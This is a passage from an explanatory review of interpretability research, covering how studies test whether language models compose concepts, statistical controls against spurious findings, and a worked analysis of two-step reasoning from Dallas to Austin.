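The method worked badly for verbs. Steering towards a synonym, antonym or past tense never succeeded when the verb stayed the same. When the researchers steered the model from "break" to "sink" in the past tense, it output "sought", and when they steered it from "hide" to "sink", it output "slid". They suggest that the "sink" module may represent words beginning with s, which would make it another group that doesn't match its name.

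#### The layers

Eight of the ten country modules begin in the first layer. The China module spans nearly all layers, while the Nigeria module lies mostly in the early and middle ones. The relation modules for country facts occupy roughly the last quarter to half of the model. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete things in early layers and more abstract relations in later ones.

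This order doesn't mean that the model builds the relations from the countries. The capital module stays largely the same from country to country, so the model can't be computing it from "China". A module that spans many layers also isn't evidence of repeated computation, because an early layer could write "China" to the residual stream once and the SAEs in later layers could keep detecting it.

#### Two modules without a later group

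Combined steering succeeded, which is strong evidence that the modules influence the answer and can be recombined, but it doesn't show that a later group in the model combines them. Deng and colleagues measured only the model's predictions, and the results could be explained by the modules' effects simply adding together at the output.

Suppose the Nigeria module adds 3 to the logits of "Abuja" and "Naira", Nigeria's currency, and the capital module adds 3 to the logits of "Abuja" and "Beijing". If the only other candidate is "Yuan", with a logit of 0, then "Abuja" has a logit of 6, and "Naira" and "Beijing" each have 3. "Abuja" therefore has a probability of 91%, although no part of the model has combined "Nigeria" with "capital". This explanation fits the researchers' description of the modules as promoting words related to a country or to a type of fact.

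To test for composition, a researcher would have to find a later group for Abuja and record its activity with only the Nigeria module active, only the capital module active, both and neither. If activating both raised the group's activity by more than the sum of their separate effects, that would be evidence that the group depends on the combination. If the group's activity didn't change in any condition, the modules would be affecting the answer through other routes.

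### A small transformer that matches positions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, did measure a later unit. They studied a transformer with two layers that process the prompt and two that write the answer. Each prompt defines some letters as colours and gives an example of a rule. For instance, if B is blue and D is pink, the prompt might define

B S D = pink blue pink

B is in first place and D in third, so the rule S outputs the colours of the third, first and third symbols. If A is red and B is blue, the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The model correctly answered 94% of 2,000 test prompts, which contained combinations of letters and rules it had not seen in training.

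#### Reading the rule

Tang and colleagues traced the answer to a small set of attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each move one kind of information between tokens. The head that contributes most to the answer, which they call the output head, combines the position that the rule requires next, such as "third", with the position of each colour's letter in the question. It copies the colour for which the two positions match.

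This works because attention takes the dot product of a vector from the place that needs information, called the query, and a vector from each place that might supply it, called the key. In a simplified example where (1, 0) stands for "first" and (0, 1) for "third", the dot product is 1 if the query and key are the same and 0 if they differ. The interaction over the four combinations of query and key is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Where the head attends depends on the query and key together.

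#### Testing it

If this account is correct, swapping the positions attached to A and B should make the output head attend to the wrong colour. Tang and colleagues made the swap in an earlier head that supplies the positions for the keys, and kept the queries unchanged. The output head's attention moved from red to blue, as predicted. Shuffling the positions at random did not produce this shift.

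This is evidence of composition because the researchers changed one earlier part, held the other fixed and measured the later unit. The final answer changed less. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, and the logits moved only partly towards the swapped colours. Two other heads also contribute to the answer, so controlling one head was not enough to determine it.

The same model is an example of the OR case in a trained network. Several heads support each step, so removing any one head hardly reduced the model's accuracy. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time and looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

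One step behaved more like AND. To find the position that the rule requires, the model needs the locations of a letter and of the rule symbol S, which separate heads supply. Tang and colleagues think that it subtracts one location from the other. The information about position survived when only these two heads were left in the first part of the model, but removing either one disrupted it. Because both heads are needed, the researchers had to remove one head at a time for this step, whereas to trace the keys they could keep one head at a time and ablate the rest.

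The study found a similar circuit in a second model with three layers in each part, but it covered only attention heads, not MLP neurons. The mechanism is also narrow, since writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced performance to chance.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also train a model so that its connections are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few inputs, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

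They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

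*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the claim that the connections in weight-sparse models are easier to understand. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

#### Closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

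The first neuron generalises over both kinds of mark, since either one activates it. The second computes a weighted sum with one positive and one negative part. The attention head then combines their information by multiplication, because the value it copies depends on how strongly it attends to the mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them.

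#### Counting brackets

Gao and colleagues describe another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over all tokens so far, and a later head fires only if the average is high enough. Like the AND rule, this applies a threshold to a sum, but the model first divides the sum by the length of the text.

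That difference leads to specific predictions. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15. These invented cases show what the model should do:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets, wrong |

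Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the real model. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment made it close a flat list with two brackets, and it closed long nested lists with only one. The errors on long lists varied with the strength of the averaged signal. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness was not specific to sparse training.

These tests meet the requirement that a proposed function should hold for combinations the researcher didn't use to find it. They also suggest that the model uses a rule that doesn't track the list's structure, because a model that tracked it would have handled the stray bracket and the long list correctly.

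In the diagram of this circuit, the researchers removed or merged some redundant parts by hand and omitted 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. They say they are "reasonably confident" in their account of this circuit, compared with "confident" in their account of the quotation mark circuit.

#### Variables and ordinary models

A third circuit resembles a chained lookup. The model has to track whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues believe the circuit works this way after inspecting it, but they say it is only partly interpretable.

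They also tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used the bridges to translate that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

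The bridge experiments measured the ordinary model's output, so they don't show that the ordinary model combines the signals in the same way as the sparse one. Applying the method to much larger models would also be difficult. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the strongest systems. Even in their small models, concepts in the more complex tasks were spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

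## Checking for results that chance or the method would produce anyway

A successful intervention may still be weak evidence, because another group of neurons might have had the same effect, or the method might work equally well on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this story and argues that research on neural networks often makes similar mistakes.

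The salmon result came from testing many locations without allowing for their number. Suppose a researcher tests 400 groups of neurons for a link to wheels and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time. About 20 groups will pass even if none is linked to wheels. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here from 5% to 0.0125%. The paper reproduces the error with a version of BERT that has random weights and so has learned nothing about sentiment. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews.

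### Random groups of neurons

Switching off any 90 neurons in a layer may change what the network does. To find out whether a wheel group is special, a researcher can repeat the intervention on random groups and count how many have at least as large an effect:

p = (1 + random groups with at least as large an effect) / (1 + all random groups)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this formula to compare a network with random networks, but it also works for comparing a group of neurons with random groups. With 20 random groups, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 4.8%. Reaching the corrected threshold of 0.0125% would take at least 7,999 random groups.

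The random groups should be the same size as the tested group and come from the same layer, as in Birardi and Paulo's experiment, but they should also be about as active. Suppose each of the ten neurons in a wheel group has an activation of 3, while a typical neuron in the layer has 0.1. Switching off the wheel group removes 30 units of activity, compared with 1 for ten typical neurons. This would probably have a larger effect even if the wheel group had no connection with cars. In a transformer, the researcher should also match the lengths of the vectors that the neurons write to the residual stream.

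A random group matched for activity can still be too weak a control. If 100 neurons each write a vector of length 1, the sum has length 100 when all the vectors point the same way, but only 10 when they are at right angles to each other. Neurons that do the same job will therefore often move the residual stream further than random neurons with the same activity. A group for an unrelated concept, such as dogs, is a stricter control because its neurons also work together.

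### Networks with random weights

Random groups test the choice of neurons, but not the rest of the method. To test the whole method, researchers can apply it to a network of the same design with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

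For each size, they compared the trained model with three versions that had learned little or nothing. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

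Heap and his team then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and judge whether marked words in a text fitted the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored somewhat lower. The results were similar when the team trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changed their size.

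Chen showed that this kind of test can be passed without reading the description. Such a shortcut probably doesn't explain the overlap, though, because it should also have raised the noise control's score.

A likelier explanation is that a random network still responds similarly to a word each time it appears. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, training equipment and running shoes. A language model can easily describe a feature that responds to one word, but this feature doesn't show that the network has a concept of training.

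#### Telling words from concepts

Heap and colleagues found that another measure did separate trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the first token, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. This quantity, called entropy, is 0 if the feature fires on only one token. With logarithms to base 2, it is 3 if the activity is spread evenly over eight tokens.

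In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. To show that later layers build more abstract concepts, a researcher should look for features like these, since a high average score for the descriptions is not enough.

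Heap and his co-authors say the result doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. They cite two earlier studies in which SAEs did distinguish trained networks from random ones, one on single-layer transformers and the other on models that play chess. They suggest that language may be a special case because many concepts are tied to rare words, so the input already has the structure that an SAE looks for.

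#### What the later layers add

Random networks are also a useful control for claims that a concept is readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with linear probes, simple models that predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. Each experiment used 100 random networks for comparison.

In the first experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. They did much better than guessing, but the trained network was not statistically distinguishable from the random ones in any layer. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

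The third experiment tested whether Pythia with 160 million parameters represents the location of places. The random networks kept the trained embeddings. A probe predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and still predicted about 38% after the random layers. With the trained layers, the probe did slightly better than with the embeddings, and by the end of the model it did clearly better than with the random layers. A researcher who compared the trained layers only with guessing would therefore credit them with information about location that was already in the embeddings.

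For a claim that layers 5 to 10 build "car" from "wheel", the most relevant control would keep the first four layers as trained and randomise only layers 5 to 10. If "car" were still just as readable in layer 10, its readability there would not be evidence that the trained layers had learned to build it. The paper lists this kind of partial randomisation among several controls, along with shuffled labels and partly trained networks, and notes that they take little compute because they need no retraining. It also calls passing a comparison with random networks a low bar.

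### Other data, seeds and numbers of groups

A result may depend on one of the many small choices researchers make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study in which different teams of neuroscientists analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and reached different results. The paper reports that the circuits researchers find in neural networks also vary with minor details of the experiment.

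To check neuron groups, a researcher can draw a new sample of inputs many times and form the groups again each time. If two neurons end up together in 48 of 50 runs, the data support treating them as one unit, but if they do so in only 20, at least one of them may not belong in the group. The researcher should repeat this with other numbers of groups and other random starting points for the algorithm, then report the average and spread over all runs, because the best run will look better than a typical one.

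Retraining the network itself is a stronger test. Neuron 409 in one copy has no particular relation to neuron 409 in another, so the researcher has to compare the copies' concepts and connections. If several copies all have a car group that depends on a wheel group, the finding isn't a quirk of one training run.

Repeating an experiment reveals unstable results, but not an error that the method produces every time. Heap and his team repeated their tests on the smallest model with five random seeds, and the random networks kept producing features that were easy to describe.

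### Other circuits that fit equally well

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly can be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could test a very large share of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

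They first listed every possible circuit in this network and kept the 85 that gave the right answers with everything else removed. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted all the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, and 159 passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So a perfect score did not single out one algorithm or one set of neurons.

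The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. Large networks perform many tasks, which may limit the number of explanations, but their size increases it.

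Méloux and colleagues couldn't list all the circuits in larger networks, but they trained one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, so the 85 circuits are not all separate explanations of the network. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than a language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

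They also consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same evidence. If the aim is to predict or control a network, these explanations may serve equally well. But the claim that a network builds "car" from "wheel" is about what happens inside the network, so it becomes doubtful if an explanation without a wheel group fits all the same evidence.

#### Telling the candidates apart

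Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher switches off every neuron outside it.

| | Ordinary input | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | X | 1 | 0 |
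| Only B | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network on ordinary inputs. The two smaller circuits are the same size, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. Setting each neuron to 1 separately shows that only the circuit with both neurons is right. The completeness score would also show that the smaller circuits are incomplete, because the network still does the whole task when A is switched off.

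In this example, the researcher knows which neurons to set, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates. The researcher can look for a rival by removing the wheel group from the candidates and searching again for earlier neurons that predict the car group's activity. If another group predicts it equally well, the researcher has to intervene on both groups. If the search finds no such group, the claim has more support, though a rival may still exist.

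### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The search for rivals becomes much harder when a concept doesn't have to match a fixed set of neurons. The rotation in distributed alignment search is an example of an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it.

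Two of the assumptions explain why. The first is that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, so the activations always identify the input. The second is that some pattern of activations in the layer leads to each possible answer. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can write back whatever pattern leads to the answer that the algorithm predicts, so the swap succeeds even though the map has done the computation instead of the network.

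Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. In a small network with random weights, their most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a task like the one with two pairs of shapes.

They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible map, untrained models of every size matched this algorithm perfectly. After training, the two smallest models could also be matched to it, although they never learned the task.

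#### How to limit the problem

Linear maps are a better guide than more complex maps to what a model has learned. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. They are still an imperfect guide, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

A fixed group of neurons is even stricter, because no map can recombine the activations. This strictness is an argument for neuron groups, but in the small network, matching variables directly to neurons generally gave the lowest accuracy, so the approach may miss concepts spread across many neurons. Sutter and his co-authors found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the concept is represented linearly.

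Another check is to test the map on new inputs. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible map failed on the new ones, apparently because it had learned something about particular names instead of a general rule. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can use limited data to learn one that works on other inputs.

Méloux and his co-authors describe a dispute over whether distributed alignment search can misrepresent a network by activating pathways that are normally dormant. One pragmatic defence of the method was that researchers can still use its results to predict and control the network. That may be enough for steering a model, but it doesn't establish that one concept is built from another.

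### Choosing the strength of an intervention

Researchers who amplify a group have to decide by how much, and they often try several strengths. Suppose a group has no real effect, but each test has a 5% chance of appearing to show one. With seven strengths in each direction, the chance that at least one of the 14 tests succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

The true figure would be lower because neighbouring strengths give similar results, but it would still be well above 5%. In Birardi and Paulo's experiment with literary characters, choosing the best of several combinations of groups for each pair likewise gave a higher success rate than using one combination for all pairs.

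Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the strength before looking at the results. A reasonable choice is a level that the group often reaches on real inputs, which also avoids pushing it far beyond its normal range. If they don't know what strength will work, they can choose it on one set of inputs and report the effect on another. They should choose the best strength for each random group in the same way.

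Psychologists adopted a similar rule after many of their published findings failed to replicate. They register their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this for interpretability, but exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. A researcher can therefore try every strength while looking for a wheel group, as long as a separate test follows.

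### Two ways in which ablation can mislead

Ablation can make an unimportant group look important if it produces activity that never normally occurs in the network. Suppose a neuron's activation x is always between 4 and 6, and a later neuron computes ReLU(3 − x). The later neuron outputs zero on every real input. Ablating the first neuron by setting x to zero raises the later neuron's activation to 3, which may disrupt the layers after it. The network's answer may then change only because the ablation switched on a neuron that normally plays no part in the task.

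Setting x to its average of 5 avoids this problem, but an average can be abnormal too. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, it is never 5. An interchange intervention is usually safer. The researcher can also compare all three methods and check whether activations in later layers stay within their normal range. If the effect is large only when the group is set to zero, it is probably an artefact.

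The opposite error is to conclude that an important group of neurons does nothing because removing it has no visible effect, when another part of the network has made up for its loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that ablating causally important parts of a language model can leave its behaviour unchanged. They called this compensation the hydra effect.

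There are two versions of this, which need different tests. In the OR rule, the backup is already active, as with the attention heads that Tang and colleagues studied. In other cases, the backup becomes active only when the main group is switched off. For example, let a be the activity of a wheel group and c the activity of a backup, with

c = ReLU(1 − a)

and let the car group's activity be a + c. When a is 1, c is 0 and the car group's activity is 1. When the researcher switches off a, c rises to 1 and the car group doesn't change.

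| Intervention | Car group, backup already active | Car group, backup silent at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel group off | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel group off, backup held at its original activity | 1 | 0 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 |

Switching off the wheel group alone gives the same result in both cases. Holding the backup fixed reveals the wheel group's role only if the backup was silent to begin with. In either case, switching off both shows that at least one of them matters. Finding the backup is hard. A good first step is to record all the groups in the layers between and see which become more active after the ablation, though this won't reveal a backup that was active all along.

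### What each kind of evidence rules out

The controls make each result more trustworthy, but they don't change what kind of evidence it is. The table applies to results that have passed them.

| Evidence | What it rules out | Rival that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation: the wheel and car groups fire on the same inputs | The two groups are unrelated on these inputs | Both respond to things that occur together, or to a shared topic |
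| Readable concept: a probe finds "wheel" in a layer | The layer has lost the information | The network carries the information but doesn't use it |
| Attribution: the wheel group has a high score for the car group | The car group is insensitive to the wheel group near the activities tested | The estimate is wrong for larger changes, or the score is right but the rule could be AND, OR or a sum |
| Steering: amplifying the wheel group makes the answer "car" more likely | The wheel group has no influence on the answer | The influence bypasses the car group |
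| Separate intervention on parts: the researcher sets wheels and bodies independently and records the car group | The car group merely copies a common source, or combines the two by a different rule | The rule holds only for these inputs, or the groups carry other concepts than their names suggest |
| Mediation: holding the car group fixed removes the wheel group's effect on the answer | The effect reaches the answer entirely by another route | The car group could combine its inputs by any of several rules, or its neurons could pass on unrelated information |
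| New combinations: the proposed rule predicts the car group's activity on combinations not used to find it | The rule only fits the combinations used to find it | Another rule, or another set of neurons, makes the same predictions |

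## The capital of the state containing Dallas, worked from start to finish

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model has to get from Dallas to Austin, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. Researchers have traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, do this. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model when it came out in October 2024, so all three are far weaker than the strongest systems of 2026.

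### The claim and its rivals

The claim has two steps. A group of neurons or features for Dallas activates a group for Texas. The Texas group then combines with groups for "capital" to activate a group that promotes the word "Austin":

Texas ≈ f(Dallas)

say Austin ≈ g(Texas, capital)

The main rival is a direct association between Dallas and Austin:

say Austin ≈ h(Dallas, capital)

In that case, "Austin" doesn't depend on the Texas group, even if that group is active. Only some interventions would have different results under the two accounts.

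| Change inside the model | Two steps | Direct association |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall | Texas and "say Austin" fall |
| Switch off Texas, leave Dallas on | "say Austin" falls | "say Austin" stays the same |
| Replace Texas with California, leave Dallas on | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | The answer remains "Austin" |
| Switch off Dallas, hold Texas at its original activity | "say Austin" stays the same | "say Austin" falls |

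Switching off Dallas alone therefore can't distinguish between the two routes. A model could also use both, which would produce partial effects in the last three rows.

A second possible explanation is that the Texas group matters, but no later group combines it with "capital". The effects of the Texas and "capital" groups could instead add up at the output, as with Deng and colleagues' country and relation modules. This explanation also predicts "Sacramento" when California replaces Texas, so that experiment can't rule it out.

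### Varying the city

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared the Dallas question with the same question about Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals for Llama. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions about capitals for Gemma, half with a U.S. state as the intermediate step and half with another country. One of these asks for the capital of the state containing Fort Smith, which is in Arkansas, and another asks for the capital of the country containing Munich.

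Changing only the place helps separate the groups for the place from the groups for the rest of the question. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the first version of Birardi and Paulo's paper, did this with the Dallas and Oakland questions. It reports that 64% of features transferred when one place replaced another, and that the average layer of these features was 6.3. Features that promote a particular answer were more specialised, and their average layer was 16.4. This order fits the two-step claim, but it would also fit a direct association, since that too needs early features for the question and late features for the answer.

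All these questions are about capitals, so they don't test which groups are active when the answer isn't a capital. "The governor of the state containing Dallas is" would require Texas but not the concept of a capital, and "The mayor of Dallas is" would require neither. If the Texas group were just as active in the question about the mayor, its activity in the original question would not be evidence that the model needs it there. There is some reason to expect this, because Patel and colleagues found a feature in Gemma's graph for the Dallas question that responds to the names of states and promotes the word "governor", which is irrelevant to the question.

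### Finding the groups

For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP layers. They calculated an attribution graph for the question, removed the less important features and read texts that activated the rest. Then they sorted the features by hand into groups called supernodes, such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They chose the groups and their names before measuring the effects of any intervention, so those effects couldn't influence the grouping. The researchers selected this question from their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

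Arora and colleagues repeated the exercise in Llama with MLP neurons. They scored the neurons with RelP and kept those above a threshold, which left 257 for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
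| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 | "State" in English; "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | "Capital" in English; "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | One covers words ending in "un" |

The six groups match the categories from Haiku. Arora and colleagues call this striking because both the model and the units are different. But they knew the earlier result and chose fewer than one in ten of the available neurons, so the match is not an independent discovery. Some of the group names also overstate how specific the neurons are. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, and one responds to various places in Texas, so the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups are not clearly distinct.

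ADAG, the automatic method by Arora and colleagues, avoids this selection by hand. They applied it to all 50 questions and divided the neurons into 64 groups. One group, C44, was labeled "Dallas Texas". If the label is accurate, C44 combines two concepts, Dallas and Texas, that must be separated to test the claim, so switching it off can't show which of them the answer "Austin" depends on.

#### The intermediate place in 100 questions

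Patel and colleagues tested whether their method, in which GPT-5 mini sorts feature descriptions, would find a group for the intermediate place in each of 100 questions. It did for 97. In two of the other three graphs, features for the place were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and the third had no such features. The researchers counted a group if its name matched the name of the place, and they corrected mistakes in this matching by hand.

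The result shows that the attribution graphs nearly always contain features related to the intermediate place. It is weaker evidence that Gemma uses those features as a step, because GPT-5 mini can presumably connect Dallas to Texas without the graph. GPT-5 mini is also instructed to keep groups that represent intermediate steps, although it must take their names from the feature descriptions. Graphs for questions like the one about the mayor would show how often the method finds a state that Gemma doesn't need for the answer.

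The names can also hide differences in meaning. In the Dallas graph, a feature that GPT-5 mini described as "capital (economics)" fires mostly on the word "capital" in texts about loans and markets. It may be active here only because the question contains the same word.

To compare Gemma's MLP neurons with its transcoder features, Patel and colleagues kept enough neurons per graph for GPT-5 mini to group about as many neurons (32) as features (27). For the question about Burlington, it found a group for Vermont only among the features. For the one about Wilmington, Delaware, it found groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey only among the features. These are examples, and the figure of 97 out of 100 applies only to the features. When a group is missing, the concept could be spread over neurons that have no clear individual descriptions, in which case a method based on descriptions would miss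 it.

### From Dallas to Texas

In Haiku's attribution graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which features for "state" also partly activate. Separately, the features for the word "capital" activate the "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then make "Austin" a more likely output, both directly and through the "say Austin" group. An edge also runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

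The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, including uninterpretable error terms, and takes the attention patterns as given. To test the graph on Haiku itself, the researchers inhibited each group and measured the others. Inhibiting Dallas lowered the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas. These effects match the graph and are more informative than a change in the answer, because they show that the two branches are largely separate.

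Part of this agreement may come from the method. The researchers choose an intervention layer and hold the activations before it at their changed values, which prevents indirect effects there. Features before that layer are therefore certain to show the direct effects that the graph predicts, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the test is trivial for those features. The fall in the Texas group is evidence about Haiku only to the extent that the group's features lie after the intervention layer, so the researchers give the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

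Inhibiting the group of neurons for Dallas made Haiku answer with the capitals of other states. This is expected if Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but also if it associates Dallas directly with Austin, because the inhibition removes the starting point of both routes. The evidence that Dallas activates Texas in this question is therefore plausible but weak. This step is more believable given Yang and colleagues' earlier study of other two-step questions, which found substantial evidence for the first step on average.

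### Replacing Texas with California

The best evidence on the second step comes from an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues kept the Dallas question, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland question. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a model that relied only on a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" should still have answered "Austin".

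They made similar swaps with other places. When the new place was not a U.S. state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism for this question. Alternatively, the "say a capital" group may promote state capitals more than other capitals when the question is about a state. Changing the answer to another capital would then require stronger activation even if all the effects simply added up at the output.

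The researchers needed different strengths and adjusted them to get a result. This matters less here than in many experiments because the predicted result is one particular word. General disruption could easily make Haiku stop answering "Austin", but it is very unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

The swap shows that the Texas group affects the answer. It doesn't test the first step, from Dallas to Texas, because the researchers activated California directly instead of having Haiku derive it from a city. It also doesn't show how much of the normal answer passes through Texas, since a strong enough California signal could override a direct path from Dallas that normally contributes a lot.

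#### Steering neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues multiplied the activity of each of their six groups in Llama by a factor between −4 and 4 and reported the most likely answers. Five groups changed the top answer. The "state" group did not, which suggests that the model either doesn't need it or has other neurons that do the same job. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as the claim predicts.

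The researchers show one factor for each result, apparently selected separately for each group, so any group had several chances to change the answer. Some of the factors are also far outside the normal range. The kinds of answer that appeared make the result more convincing than the count alone, which was five groups out of six. Still, it would be useful to compare these groups with random sets of neurons given the same choice of factors, which the main results don't do.

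Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron more systematically. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 has the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group, and its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In all 50 questions, they multiplied its activation by nine fixed factors from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. In most questions, steering this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

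The neuron evidently has a consistent role beyond the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the step from state to capital happens inside the model. But the neuron could simply affect which of two already available answers the model gives. If Dallas promotes both "Texas" and "Austin", and this neuron favours capitals, changing its activity could produce the same switch without any step from Texas to Austin.

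#### Switching off the automatic groups

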